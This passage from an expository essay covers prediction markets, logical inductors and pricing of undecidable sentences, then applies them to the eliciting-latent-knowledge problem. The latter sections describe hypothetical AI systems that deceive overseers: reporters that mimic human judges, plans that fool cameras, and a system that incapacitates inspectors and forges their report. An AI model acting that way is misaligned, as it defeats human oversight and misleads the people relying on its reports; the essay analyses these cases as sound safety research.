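The theory predicts that a trader with a "G" should value the majority share at 118.75 and one with a "B" at 81.25. Traders can then infer from the average bid how many of them have a "G", so everybody should bid the correct value from the second round on. With the parity share, a single clue gives no information about the payoff, so every bid should be 100 in every round, and the price should always be wrong by 50.

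The majority share's price was closer to its payoff than the parity share's, but by much less than the theory predicts. The average gap was about 41 experimental dollars for the majority share and about 52 for the parity share, a statistically significant difference. Prices in the majority markets tended to improve with trading, but they were within 25 of the payoff in only 43% of periods by the last round, up from 15% in the first. In the parity markets, the figure rose from 8% to 10%.

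The students' bids help explain why. In the majority markets, only 13 of the 200 first-round bids were within 3.75 of the value the theory prescribes, and students in both kinds of market tended to bid too low. Chen and Kwasnica point out that a single trader who miscalculates or bluffs can stop the price from converging. All 55 students also tended to move their bids towards the previous price, even in the parity markets, where in theory that price contained no information.

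These were small markets with students who had not traded in this setting before, but the shortfall occurs in other experimental markets too. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) summarises work by Page and Siemroth (2021), who examined 664 experimental markets from five studies. They found that prices incorporated almost all public information but less than half of traders' private information.

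### Programs in place of people

The theorems above do not cover logical inductors. They assume traders who share a starting belief and update it by Bayes' rule whenever they learn something from a price, whereas a logical inductor's traders are programs that need not have beliefs. Changing these assumptions can matter a great deal. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) show that separable shares may stop aggregating information if some traders have imprecise beliefs and dislike bets with unknown odds, and their experiment supports this. Any conclusion about logical inductors is therefore an inference from these results and from the definition of a logical inductor.

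A logical inductor has one protection that the election market lacks, because every efficient program eventually joins its pool of traders. If one efficient program can work out the caucus result and another can work out whether the election will match it, then a third can run both and bet on the election. If the election share stayed at 50 cents over a long series of such elections, all eventually settled, the third program could exploit the market, which the logical induction criterion forbids. So if efficient programs can compute both facts, the election prices must eventually reflect both, even if no share on the caucus exists. But this argument gives no guarantee for any particular election, and the third program may join the pool late and with very little weight.

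A real system would have far fewer traders, and they might not all have the same data. Suppose a chemical plant's market has a few dozen trained programs, each connected to its own sensors. One monitors a pump's inlet valve and another monitors its outlet valve. The pump overheats if exactly one of the valves is open, and each valve is open half the time, independently of the other. If the only sentence traded is "the pump will overheat within the hour", both programs value the share at 50 cents. No program can compute the answer alone, so the price may stay there indefinitely. A market that trades only sentences written by its overseers could get stuck this way whenever none of them thinks to write "the inlet valve is open".

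Suppose the same programs trade on sentences in a full formal language, but the overseers still look up only the sentence about overheating. The program that watches the inlet can bet on a sentence about the inlet valve. The program that watches the outlet can then use that sentence's price to correct the price on overheating, so the overseers would benefit from prices on sentences they had never read. This could work even for quantities that have no human name, because a formal language can describe the output of any program.

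If this is right, restricting the traded language is worse than restricting the query language. An overseer who asks only a few questions may still get well-informed answers if the market also trades many other sentences, but the answers may be poor if the market can trade only those few questions.

A full formal language lets traders share what they know through prices, but it does not make them trade the sentences that would do so. The language has a sentence for every combination of a finite set of basic claims, such as "the inlet valve is open and the outlet valve is closed", so it contains all the shares of a complete market for those claims. Complete markets are always informative by Chen and colleagues' theorem, but the theorem is about Bayesian traders who consider every share. A logical inductor's daily price list covers only the sentences that its pool's orders involve.

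Traders also need a chance of being paid. The program at the inlet can profit from revealing the valve's position only if the market eventually establishes whether the valve was open.

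## What fixes the price of a sentence that is never settled

Some sentences never pay out, even in pure mathematics. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent theory that has a computable list of axioms and is rich enough for arithmetic has undecidable sentences, which the axioms neither prove nor refute. One example for Peano arithmetic is "Peano arithmetic is consistent". A simpler kind uses a new symbol b that no axiom mentions, so nothing the deductive process outputs bears on whether b is true.

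A logical inductor also prices sentences that are never settled. These prices also converge, because a trader can profit from a price that keeps swinging even if nobody ever settles the sentence. But this doesn't explain why a price converges to 30 cents rather than 70.

### Why 30 cents can last

Suppose φ is undecidable and its price is 30 cents every day. A trader that treats this price as too low buys one share a day. After n days, its holdings are worth +0.70n dollars in the worlds where φ is true and −0.30n dollars in the worlds where φ is false. Both kinds of world remain possible forever, because the deductive process never rules out either kind. The trader's possible gains and losses both grow without limit, so it does not exploit the market.

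If the trader capped its losses at $3, it could hold only ten shares at 30 cents each and gain at most $7. In the example of the distant digits of pi, a cautious trader avoided this limit by waiting for each bet to pay before making the next. That strategy fails here because the first bet never settles.

A trader who thinks φ is too expensive is no better off. Selling n shares at 30 cents each gains 0.30n dollars if φ is false and loses 0.70n dollars if it is true. The same reasoning applies to any constant price between zero and a dollar, so trading in φ alone cannot show that any of these prices is wrong.

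No one can check such prices against a track record either. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that their markets are well calibrated on sentences that the theory decides. Suppose an efficiently generated series of such sentences includes infinitely many that the market prices near 80 cents on the day it first has to price them. If the fraction of these 80-cent sentences that are theorems tends to a limit, that limit is about 80%. The theorem doesn't cover undecidable sentences. If a market prices a thousand of them at 80 cents each, no one will ever be able to count how many came out true.

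### Why the price cannot fall to zero

The criterion does rule out the two extremes. Suppose the price of φ falls towards zero, and a trader buys one share a day at prices of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The total cost is

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1,

so the trader never risks more than a dollar. But each share is still worth a full dollar in the worlds where φ is true, and some of those worlds always remain. The trader's possible gains therefore grow without limit:

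| Purchases | Most the trader can lose | Gain if φ is true |
|---|---|---|
| 10 shares at 30 cents | $3 | $7 |
| 1,000 shares at 30 cents | $300 | $700 |
| 10 shares at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | just under $1 | about $9 |
| 1,000 shares at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | just under $1 | about $999 |

If the price falls more slowly, say through 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, buying every day would eventually cost more than any budget, so the trader buys only when the price has halved since the last purchase. If the price rises towards a dollar instead, a trader can do the same by selling.

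By the non-dogmatism theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues, the limiting price of φ is below $1 if the axioms do not prove φ, and above $0 if they do not refute it. They relate the theorem to Cromwell's rule, which the statistician Dennis Lindley named after Oliver Cromwell's plea to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". The rule forbids assigning a probability of 0 or 1 to any statement that logic neither proves nor refutes. A logical inductor can price such a statement at $0 or $1 on any given day, but its prices cannot converge to either value.

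A second theorem gives a lower bound on how far the limiting price must stay from the extremes. Let κ(φ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ on some fixed computer. There is then a positive constant C such that every undecidable φ satisfies

C × 2^(−κ(φ)) ≤ limiting price of φ ≤ 1 − C × 2^(−κ(φ)).

A trader could divide a limited budget among all sentences, giving more to the simpler ones, and use each share to buy its sentence when the price is low. The bounds are very loose and allow almost any price between zero and a dollar. If one sentence takes 20 more bits to describe than another, its floor is about a million times lower, and the theorem doesn't specify the value of C.

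### What coherence adds

Traders can also exploit inconsistent prices on several sentences, even if none of the sentences ever pays out. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of two undecidable sentences φ and ψ for which arithmetic proves "φ or ψ". Suppose φ costs 20 cents and ψ costs 30 cents, and a trader buys ten shares of each for $5 in total. Once the deductive process outputs "φ or ψ", at least one of the two sentences is true in every remaining world, so the shares are together worth at least $10. The trader has gained at least $5, though nobody will ever learn which sentence is true. If it could keep buying at those prices, it would exploit the market.

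Suppose the axioms prove that φ implies ψ, but φ costs 60 cents and ψ only 45. A trader can sell a share of φ, buy a share of ψ and keep the 15 cents. If the sentences are both true or both false, the two shares cancel out. If only ψ is true, the trader gains another dollar. The trader would lose money if only φ were true, but the deductive process rules that out when it outputs the implication.

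Because traders can do this with any logical relation, the limiting prices form a probability distribution over all worlds consistent with the axioms. A sentence and its negation together cost $1, and a sentence never costs more than anything it implies. But these laws only relate prices to each other, so φ could cost 30 cents and "not φ" 70, or the reverse.

Strictly logical links to settled sentences can fix the price of φ only by settling φ as well. For example, suppose the deductive process announces "φ or ψ" and later "not ψ". Then φ is true in every remaining world, so its price must tend to $1 even if the process never announces φ itself. If φ is undecidable, the settled sentences always leave some worlds where it is true and some where it is false, and coherence alone allows any price.

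Settled sentences can also affect an unsettled one by induction. Take an endless series of new symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, none of which appears in the axioms. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting price of "b₁ and b₂ and … and bₙ" stays above some fixed ε > 0, however large n is. They also prove that if someone adds a sentence to the axioms, the market can adapt by dividing prices, in the same way as one calculates a conditional probability, and it will be a logical inductor for the enlarged theory. So if the deductive process announces b₁ to bₙ and never mentions the next symbol, the limiting price of that symbol is

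price of "b₁ and … and bₙ₊₁" / price of "b₁ and … and bₙ",

using the limiting prices from before the announcements. Multiplying the first symbol's price by these ratios for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives the price of the whole conjunction, which cannot fall below ε. If ε is one in a thousand, at most 65 of the factors can be below 0.9, because 0.9 multiplied by itself 66 times is less than a thousandth. For all but at most 65 values of n, then, the next symbol costs at least 90 cents, although nobody will ever settle it.

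This depends on which symbols the process announces. Suppose it announces that every odd-numbered symbol is true and never mentions the even-numbered ones. The announcements are then consistent with the even-numbered symbols all being true, and also with their all being false. By the same theorem, each possibility keeps a fixed share of the probability, so the prices of the even-numbered symbols stay at least a fixed distance below $1, even after a million odd-numbered symbols have been announced true. The two cases differ because "odd ones true, even ones false" is a short rule, whereas "true up to number 48,611 and false afterwards" has to include the number, and for most large numbers a rule of this sort gets very little probability.

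Settled sentences also fail to fix the price of a less artificial sentence, "Peano arithmetic is consistent." Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows, and let the nth claim be that no proof of a contradiction from the Peano axioms has f(n) symbols or fewer. If arithmetic is consistent, each claim is a theorem, since one could check every proof up to that length. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the price of the nth claim on day n tends to $1. But the limiting price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent" is below $1, and they point out that nothing guarantees it will even be high.

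The reason is that the Peano axioms also hold in some number systems that contain extra "non-standard" numbers, larger than every ordinary one. In some of these systems, a non-standard number counts as the code of a proof of a contradiction. The deductive process can rule out every ordinary proof of a contradiction, one length at a time, without ever ruling out these systems. The market could price the general sentence at 60 cents while pricing a contradiction within any given length at almost nothing, so the 60 cents would not imply a 40% chance of somebody finding a contradiction.

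The same thing happens when a program runs forever but the axioms cannot prove that it does. The price of "this program halts" stays above zero, even though the market eventually assigns almost no probability to the program halting within any number of steps that a computable function can specify.

### Is the price a credence or an artefact?

If the proofs allow such a wide range of prices, the price must depend partly on the starting weights the algorithm gives its traders. In the earlier pool of two traders, the orders of 3 × (0.9 − p) and 7 × (0.2 − p) shares cancel at 41 cents. If the traders swapped weights, their orders would be 7 × (0.9 − p) and 3 × (0.2 − p), and the price would be 69 cents.

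When a sentence is settled, the outcome corrects the starting weights. For example, when the deductive process reaches a digit of pi, the traders who bet correctly have more to bet with next time, and the others have less. This never happens with φ, because worlds where the buyers are right and worlds where the sellers are right both remain possible.

The price of φ need not reflect the views of traders who are good at mathematics, even though traders can use their winnings on settled sentences to bet more on φ. The list contains every efficient trader, so if one trader bets well on settled sentences and buys φ, another makes the same settled bets and sells φ. Any difference in their influence therefore has to come from their starting weights or from how their bets on φ interact with their budgets. This is a strong reason to call the price an artefact. Someone could reorder the list and get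 an equally good logical inductor with a different price for φ, and no later announcement would give a reason to prefer either price.

On the other hand, evidence does not fix anyone's starting probabilities, which Bayesians call a prior. Two sensible people may begin with different priors, and we don't usually say that they have no credences. The limiting prices on unsettled sentences work as a prior too. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these prices give every finite string of new symbols at least a fixed fraction of the probability it gets in Solomonoff's idealised theory of induction, which favours simple patterns. If φ costs 30 cents and "φ and ψ" costs 12 cents, and mathematicians later adopt φ as an axiom, the market can start from a price of 12/30, or 40 cents, for ψ. So the price of an unsettled sentence can affect the market's later predictions, even if that price was arbitrary.

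I would not treat these as rival answers to one question.

 

The price is a credence in the sense that the system would bet at that price and, with a suitable action rule, act on it. But it is not evidence about whether φ is true. An overseer who sees a price of 41 cents on a sentence with no useful links to settled ones learns only how the system would bet.

The overseer can learn more from the ratios between prices of unsettled sentences. If arithmetic proves that φ implies ψ, the sentence "if φ then ψ" is settled, and traders can profit until the price of "φ and ψ" matches the price of φ. The ratio of those two prices then reflects something the traders have learned, even if both prices started from an arbitrary weighting.

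The price list does not mark which sentences are undecidable, and no program could always identify them correctly. Such a program would make it possible to decide which sentences are theorems, by setting the undecidable ones aside and searching for a proof or refutation of each of the others. No program can decide this for a theory as rich as arithmetic. An overseer who sees a sentence priced at 41 cents may therefore be unable to tell whether it will ever be settled.

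### Paying traders without a proof

One can also object to using a formal theory to determine which bets win. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it remains consistent after someone adds the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". A logical inductor for the enlarged theory will price that axiom at $1 in the limit. It will also price at $0 the claim that Peano arithmetic has a proof of a contradiction within any particular length. No trader can profit from the apparent conflict, because non-standard numbers make the two prices compatible.

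Garrabrant and colleagues stress that their framework needs only a language and some process that announces sentences in it, so the designer could choose another theory. But the designer would then have to know which theory to trust before the market opens. A more ambitious market would base traders' payouts on something other than proofs, so that a theory gained influence only if traders who relied on it made money.

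For some sentences, the market can easily decide when to pay. It can pay the holder of a share in "this program halts" a dollar when the program halts. For "this program never halts", it can pay the dollar at the start and take it back if the program halts. Neither method works for "there are infinitely many primes", because checking finitely many numbers can't confirm or refute it, although Peano arithmetic proves it.

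An infinite grid of black and white squares illustrates the difficulty. A program can calculate the colour of any square, and the sentence is "some row is entirely black". On day n, the market might inspect the first n rows and columns, pay the holder a dollar if one of those rows is black so far, and take the dollar back the next day before looking again. But suppose each row k has a single white square, in column 2k. On day n, row n still looks black because its white square is in column 2n, which has not been inspected. The holder therefore has a dollar every day, though the sentence is false.

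A game between the buyer and the seller avoids this problem. The buyer names a row, the seller then names a column, and the buyer wins the dollar if the square where they meet is black. If row 17 is entirely black, a trader that always names row 17 can buy at any price below a dollar and profit every time. If every row has a white square, a seller can search along whichever row the buyer names until it finds one. Given enough time for these searches, the price should move towards the truth without a proof either way. Each game has to end after one round. If players could keep revising their choices, a share's value might switch between a dollar and nothing forever, and it would be impossible to tell which traders had run out of money.

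The game is less satisfactory for more complicated sentences. One example is the sentence "every page has an entirely black row", said of an infinite book with one such grid on each page. On page x, the top row is entirely black if program x never halts, and row t below it is entirely black if program x halts at exactly step t. All other rows contain white squares. Every program either halts at some step or never halts, so the sentence is true, and Peano arithmetic proves it. A logical inductor for Peano arithmetic therefore prices it at $1 in the limit.

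In the game, the seller picks a page, then the buyer names a row on it, and then the seller names a column. To be sure of winning, a buyer would need a program that finds the black row on every page. Such a program would also determine which programs halt, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that. The seller has no sure way to win either, since every page has a black row. The price would depend on how well the buyers guess which programs halt, so it could stay well below a dollar for a sentence that is certainly true.

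## The link to eliciting latent knowledge

What a price predicts depends on what decides the traders' payouts. Neither a proof nor a game on a grid can settle a sentence such as "the diamond is in the vault", so a market on that sentence needs evidence from the world. The choice of evidence largely determines whether prices can help with eliciting latent knowledge, a problem that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, set out in 2021.

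### The vault and the reporter

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The vault has a camera and many locks, motors and other devices, which the system can combine in ways too complicated for the owner to follow. The core of the system is a predictor, a model that takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

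But footage can look good when the diamond is gone. A plan might swap the diamond for a fake, or let a thief put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor would correctly predict footage of a safe diamond, and the owner would approve the plan. To make that prediction, the predictor must somehow have taken the fake or the picture into account. If the owner knew about either one, she could reject the plan without understanding the rest of it.

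Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, which answers human questions using the predictor's internal state. In their sketch, the predictor and the reporter share the part of a neural network that infers what is happening, and separate parts then produce the footage and the answers. The obvious way to train the reporter is on questions that people can answer with confidence. For example, a weak AI could operate the vault, so that people could follow everything it did and easily spot any tampering. The developers would then hope that the reporter kept answering correctly when a stronger AI made plans that nobody could follow.

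Two different reporters would do well in this training. A direct translator answers according to what the predictor represents as true. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the direct translator can check whether any point inside the vault contains the diamond. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from seeing the predicted footage and the actions. When a thief has taken the diamond and fooled the camera perfectly, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

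On easy questions the two reporters give the same answers, because people's conclusions are correct. They get the same score, so the training data gives no reason to expect one rather than the other. If people sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces them.

Christiano and colleagues look for any plausible case in which a proposal fails, because they want one that keeps working however capable AI systems become. They do not claim that training would usually produce a human simulator. They count only clear failures, where the question is straightforward, the answer is plainly wrong and the model has information showing that it is wrong. For example, they would count a wrong answer about whether a diamond has been stolen, but not one about whether it is still the same diamond after someone has replaced its atoms one at a time over many years, since people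 could reasonably disagree about that.

### When traders bet on the judges

A market seems to avoid this difficulty because the owner can look up a price instead of training a reporter. In the simplest version, traders bet on English sentences and human judges decide which bets win. For example, each night the market prices "the diamond is in the vault", and in the morning the judges watch the footage and announce a verdict.

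Over 100 nights, the judges are right 97 times. On the other three, a thief takes the diamond without leaving any trace on the footage, and the judges say it is still there. The market pays traders according to the judges' verdicts, so a trader that forecasts every verdict is paid as if right 100 times, while a trader that is always right about the diamond itself is paid as if right only 97 times.

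If each trader has $100 and the logarithmic utility that Wolfers and Zitzewitz assumed, the price is the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by wealth. On the 97 ordinary nights, the traders agree and do not trade with each other. On the nights of the thefts, the trader who forecasts the judges gives the sentence a 95% probability, and the one who tracks the diamond gives it 5%.

| Undetected theft | Price of "the diamond is in the vault" | Money afterwards: forecasts the judges | Money afterwards: tracks the diamond |
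|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 cents | $190 | $10 |
| Second | 90.5 cents | $199.45 | $0.55 |
| Third | 94.8 cents | $199.97 | $0.03 |

On the first of these nights, the trader who forecasts the judges buys 180 shares from the other trader for $90, and the verdict makes them worth $180. By the third theft, the trader who forecasts the judges has nearly all the money, and the price is nearly 95 cents even though the diamond is gone.

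The successful trader may know about the theft too. Knowing that there is a fake, and how good it is, helps a trader predict whether the judges will notice it. A trader could therefore have a detailed model of the theft and still buy shares in "the diamond is in the vault", because the shares pay out according to the judges' verdict. The price would not reveal the theft, which is what the owner most wants to know about, even though the trader used that knowledge to place its bets.

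Better traders would not correct this. If the deductive process announces the judges' verdicts, then as the market improves, its prices predict those verdicts more accurately, including the mistaken ones. Such prices give the human simulator's answer.

The judges could instead settle only sentences about nights when a weak AI ran the vault and they could follow everything it did. Both traders would then win every settled bet and neither would take money from the other, so they would be tied in the same way as the two reporters. Sentences about harder nights would never be settled, so their prices would depend on the starting weights of traders who agree on everything the judges have checked.

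Trading separate sentences about the diamond and the judges' verdict would help. At the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio described a "truthification pipeline", which rewrites an AI system's training data so that verified facts and claims people have made appear in different forms. A market could likewise have one sentence for "the diamond is in the vault" and another for "the judges will announce that it is". The verdicts would then settle only the second sentence. Settling the first would still require verified facts, which nobody has when a theft deceives everybody. According to the workshop's account, Bengio's approach doesn't fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge but does give sufficient guarantees for safety.

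### Sensors, inspections and staged thefts

Instruments could settle the bets in place of judges. If the owner puts a scale under the diamond's pedestal, the market can trade the sentence "the scale will show the diamond's full weight at midnight". The price then forecasts the scale's reading, just as a price settled by a maintenance log forecasts what technicians will log. The price will therefore not fall if a thief swaps the diamond for a fake of the same weight.

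The owner can learn more by comparing several instruments. If the market gives a 98% probability that the camera will show a diamond but only a 5% probability that the scale will show its full weight, something is probably wrong. Christiano and colleagues favour independent sensors but do not want to rely on them. A capable enough system might find plans that fool them all at once, and people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI.

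A later investigation can do better because it may discover what everyone missed on the night. Suppose a jeweller examines the stone a year later and the market pays according to her report. If she recognises two of the three fakes, a trader who tracks the diamond matches her report 99 times out of 100, one who forecasts the judges on the night matches it 98 times, and one who forecasts the jeweller matches it every time. The price therefore becomes a forecast of her report, which is closer to the truth about the diamond but still wrong about the fake she misses.

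Inspecting every vault would be expensive, but the owner could inspect a random tenth of them. The market would trade "inspectors open the vault and find the diamond" and "inspectors open the vault". Dividing the first price by the second gives the probability that an inspection would find the diamond. This ratio gets tested regularly, unlike the ratio for a pump that the system always repairs. Ten random inspections in 100 nights have only a 27% chance of including any of the three thefts. Over thousands of nights, though, traders who foresee what inspectors find will gain at the expense of those who only forecast the footage.

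This works only if inspectors can recognise a theft and the AI system cannot interfere with them. A system that searches for actions with high predicted scores could find plans that deceive the inspectors as well as the camera. In the case that most concerns Christiano and colleagues, the system incapacitates the inspectors and writes their report. The price of "inspectors will report that the diamond is there" would then be high and accurate even if the diamond had been stolen.

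The owner could also ask people to stage thefts and then say what they did. Christiano and colleagues consider this as a source of training data for the reporter. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the person staging the theft uses number 9. An observer who checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 will conclude that nothing is wrong. In a market, the person who staged the theft could settle the bet, and traders who only predict what an observer would say would lose money.

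But a trader could win these bets by checking all 100 weaknesses, without looking for methods people could not have thought of. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a theft that corrupts the camera's memory through a property of transistors that no human understands. Nobody could stage such a theft, so no settled bet would reward a trader for reporting one. AI assistants might teach people enough science to understand such thefts, but training assistants that can explain everything the predictor has learned might take far more computation than training the predictor.

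### Pricing what a judge would conclude after hearing the arguments

*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes a different approach to the judges' mistakes, which is to predict what a human judge would conclude after hearing the relevant arguments. One model, the market maker, predicts the probability that the judge will eventually give to a claim. A second model, the adversary, writes an argument meant to move that prediction as far as possible. The market maker revises its prediction after each argument, and the exchange continues until the predictions stop changing. The judge's final estimate, given all the arguments, determines how accurate the predictions were. After training, the developers keep the market maker and discard the adversary.

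Suppose the market maker starts with a 95% probability that the judge will conclude that the diamond is in the vault. The adversary points out a small tear in the picture that covers the camera, and this argument would reduce the judge's probability to 20%. Hubinger compares the adversary to a trader in a prediction market who can change the outcome after placing a bet. It could buy "no" for 5 cents and then present the argument, which would make the share worth 80 cents. If the price is p and an argument moves the probability to q, the expected profit on each dollar is

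q/p − 1 if q is above p, and (1 − q)/(1 − p) − 1 if q is below p.

A stable price therefore suggests that no available argument would change the judge's mind much. With enough training, the market maker should predict 20% before anybody has presented an argument.

The proposal builds on an earlier one, AI safety via debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge. Hubinger argues that debate shows the judge only the two most convincing positions, while market making can include arguments for any position. He also lets the adversary question and inspect a saved copy of itself from an earlier round. If that copy lied, the adversary would have an incentive to expose the lie, because doing so would move the prediction a lot.

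Both models are supposed to be myopic, meaning each tries to do well only on its current step. Otherwise the adversary could earn more by revealing its information in small pieces. Hubinger expects that checking that a model doesn't plan ahead at all will be easier than checking how far ahead it plans.

He accepts that the judge might find some false arguments more convincing than any true ones, even after hearing every reply. A commenter on the proposal raised the more extreme possibility that the first argument could persuade the judge to stop reading. The prediction would then be stable because the judge would not read any later arguments.

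The predictions might also never settle. In another commenter's example, the question is how many coins in a large set landed heads, and the judge counts each unseen coin as half a head. An adversary that reveals one coin at a time moves the estimate by half a head with each reveal. If it revealed everything, the market maker would learn to give the true total at the start, and the adversary would have nothing left to gain. Hubinger replied that a properly myopic adversary would not consider how its habits affect the market maker's predictions. He added that nobody knows whether the checks he proposes could reliably produce such an adversary.

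Long arguments are a further difficulty. If the judge can add only two numbers at a time, checking the sum of a long list takes about as many steps as there are numbers. Hubinger's solution is to let the adversary quote the market maker's own predictions. The judge can add the predicted totals for the two halves of the list, and those predictions can rest on predictions for still shorter lists, down to single numbers that the judge can check. But not every question breaks down into easier ones. A commenter pointed out that the adversary could support "2 + 5 = 8" with the prediction that 8 − 5 = 2, and support that with the prediction that 2 + 5 = 8.

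In the vault example, market making helps if the adversary can point to evidence of the theft that the judge can assess, because the market maker would then predict the judge's corrected view. But if the theft depends on physics that the judge could not learn from the arguments, the best prediction is that the judge will keep believing the diamond is safe. A market maker could represent the theft internally and still make that prediction. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that debate and similar methods work as well as anyone could hope, and still conclude that these methods do not solve the problem.

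*From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies market making to groups of language models and presents it as a potentially robust way to elicit honest beliefs from advanced AI. But if a judge's final opinion determines the score, the models have an incentive to reveal what they know about the diamond only when doing so helps predict that opinion.

### Formal sentences and their translator

A market doesn't need human judges if it trades only formal sentences about its own model, in the style of Garrabrant and colleagues. In the vault example, the market could price "variable 40,217 of the predictor will be above 3 at step 900 of tonight's run". Running the predictor settles the bet. A thief who hangs a picture in front of the camera can affect the result only if the picture changes what the predictor computes about the vault.

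But the owner wants to know whether the diamond is in the vault, and somebody has to turn her question into a formal sentence. If the predictor listed what was at every point in space, a programmer could write the sentence by hand. With a large neural network, nobody knows in advance which variables matter, so the developers would probably train a translator that takes a question in English and returns a formal sentence whose price gives the answer.

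Suppose the translator has found two candidates for "the diamond is in the vault":

- **Translation A:** the variables that represent the diamond's position have values that correspond to places inside the vault.
- **Translation B:** a certain program, which imitates a person watching the footage, outputs "yes" when it runs on the predicted footage.

The market can price both translations accurately. On a night when a thief fools the camera, translation A is priced near zero and translation B near a dollar. But on the nights that people can check, the translations are either both true or both false, so questions about those nights can't show which one the translator should use. If the developers' 100 answers include the three undetected thefts, recorded as nights when the diamond was safe, translation B fits all 100 and translation A fits only 97.

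Together, the translator and the market are a reporter, because they answer human questions using the predictor's internal state. They are a direct translator under translation A and a human simulator under translation B. The market's guarantee covers the price of whichever sentence the translator picks, but not whether that sentence matches the owner's question. *ARC's first technical report*, which announced the Alignment Research Center's 2021 work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The owner also can't find out which translation is right by looking up the price of "translation A is correct", because that English sentence would itself need translating or settling.

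Christiano and colleagues try to favour the direct translator by penalising some of the ways a reporter might compute its answers, and the same penalties could apply here. We could penalise complicated translations, but a correct translation may itself be complicated. We could also penalise translations that use variables the predictor computes late. The predictor computes the diamond's position before it computes the footage, so translation B, which relies on the footage, looks suspicious.

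In their counterexample, a thief first rigs the camera so that nobody will ever detect anything, and only later decides whether to take the diamond. Once the camera is rigged, it is already clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet clear whether it is. A translation about what people will believe can therefore use earlier variables than one about the diamond.

Comparing answers on many inputs is a more promising idea. Two nights might be almost identical except that the tampering is visible on only one of them. A human simulator would report a theft only on that night, and the difference might make people suspicious. Christiano and colleagues think such comparisons could strengthen penalties on computing time, because a reporter would have to do more work to keep false answers consistent. They left open whether a well-chosen set of questions could make direct translation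 the fastest way to answer.

The comparison between nights has to test the translation, because the market's consistency does not distinguish "the diamond is there" from "a person would conclude that the diamond is there". The two sentences are equally consistent with the predictor's computation.

### What prices add to a trained reporter

If the developers instead train a neural network, the reporter, to answer the owner's questions directly, a wrong answer may have one of three causes. The predictor may have been mistaken, the reporter may have misinterpreted the question, or the reporter may have interpreted it correctly but given an answer that the predictor's state doesn't support. A market rules out the third cause once the formal sentence is fixed, because the sentence's price is by definition the system's credence.

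The translation also becomes something people can examine. The developers can choose a formal sentence for "the diamond is in the vault" before they know what will happen on a given night, and use it every night. They can test it on staged thefts and search it for references to the footage. They might notice that the sentence runs an imitation of a human viewer if it is short, but probably not if it is millions of symbols long. A neural network that interprets and answers the question in the same computation would be harder to check this way.

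Overseers with access to prices can also compare translations. They can collect several formal sentences that agree on every night checked so far, then look up each sentence's price under a new plan. If one costs 3 cents and another 98 cents, they have found a case that their earlier checks did not cover. They could reject the plan or inspect the vault without knowing which translation is right. This warning requires at least one of the collected sentences to track the diamond, and some disagreements will be false alarms. But a single reporter that always gave the human simulator's answer would not reveal the disagreement at all.

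These advantages depend on the system keeping its beliefs as prices. Christiano and colleagues pose their problem for models trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a neural network's parameters to reduce its errors. Such models do not come with a list of sentences and prices, and training one to produce such a list would mean training another reporter.

### Where the problem stands

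In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped that by the end of 2022 they would have either made significant progress towards a solution to eliciting latent knowledge or understood clearly why the problem was hard. The Alignment Research Center then turned to the reasons behind a prediction. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) addresses how to distinguish a prediction that a diamond will really stay in a vault from a prediction that someone will tamper with the cameras so that it only appears to.

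The hope is to find out why the predictor normally expects the camera to show a diamond, and raise an alarm when it makes the same prediction for a different reason. On ordinary nights, the diamond appears on camera because it is in front of the camera. People could reject a plan that leads to the same footage in some other way, even if they had no translation for "diamond". They could not tell the two cases apart from the price alone, because "The camera will show a diamond" could cost 98 cents in both.

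By 2025 the idea had become part of a larger plan, which Matolcsi described in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) after leaving the Center. The plan was to search automatically for explanations of a neural network's behaviour as the network trained. People would not be able to read these explanations, but other programs could use them to detect unusual behaviour. Matolcsi doubted that this would work, partly because explanations often have to refer to goals. For example, we expect a shop to have food because its staff are competent and want to stock the shelves. Similarly, we could explain what the camera shows by saying that the vault's AI is competent and wants it to show a diamond, but this would apply equally well to an AI that guards the diamond and one that tampers with the camera.

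The Alignment Research Center's own accounts from 2026 describe detecting when something looks good for the wrong reasons as an unsolved problem. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by one of its researchers, says that nobody has managed to state the hope of detecting this as a precise mathematical conjecture. The work is mostly "on the back burner" while the Center studies how neural networks achieve good results. The researcher still thinks a working method would be valuable, because it might distinguish a world that is good from one that only looks good because someone hacked the cameras.

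The Center now concentrates on estimating how a model will behave from its parameters, without assuming that untested behaviour will resemble tested behaviour. For example, it has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple kind of neural network with random parameters more efficiently than running the network on random inputs. Its eventual aim is to estimate how often a powerful model would cause a catastrophe and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

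These estimates have something in common with a logical inductor's prices. The researcher explains the Center's use of probability through a gambler with limited computing power who bets on facts such as whether the trillionth digit of pi is even. The approach also needs a formal description of what to estimate, so somebody has to supply a mathematical function that measures how good an outcome is. The researcher writes that the Center has spent very little time on this recently. Without such a function, the owner could have an excellent estimate of how often the camera will show a diamond and still not know how often the diamond will be there.

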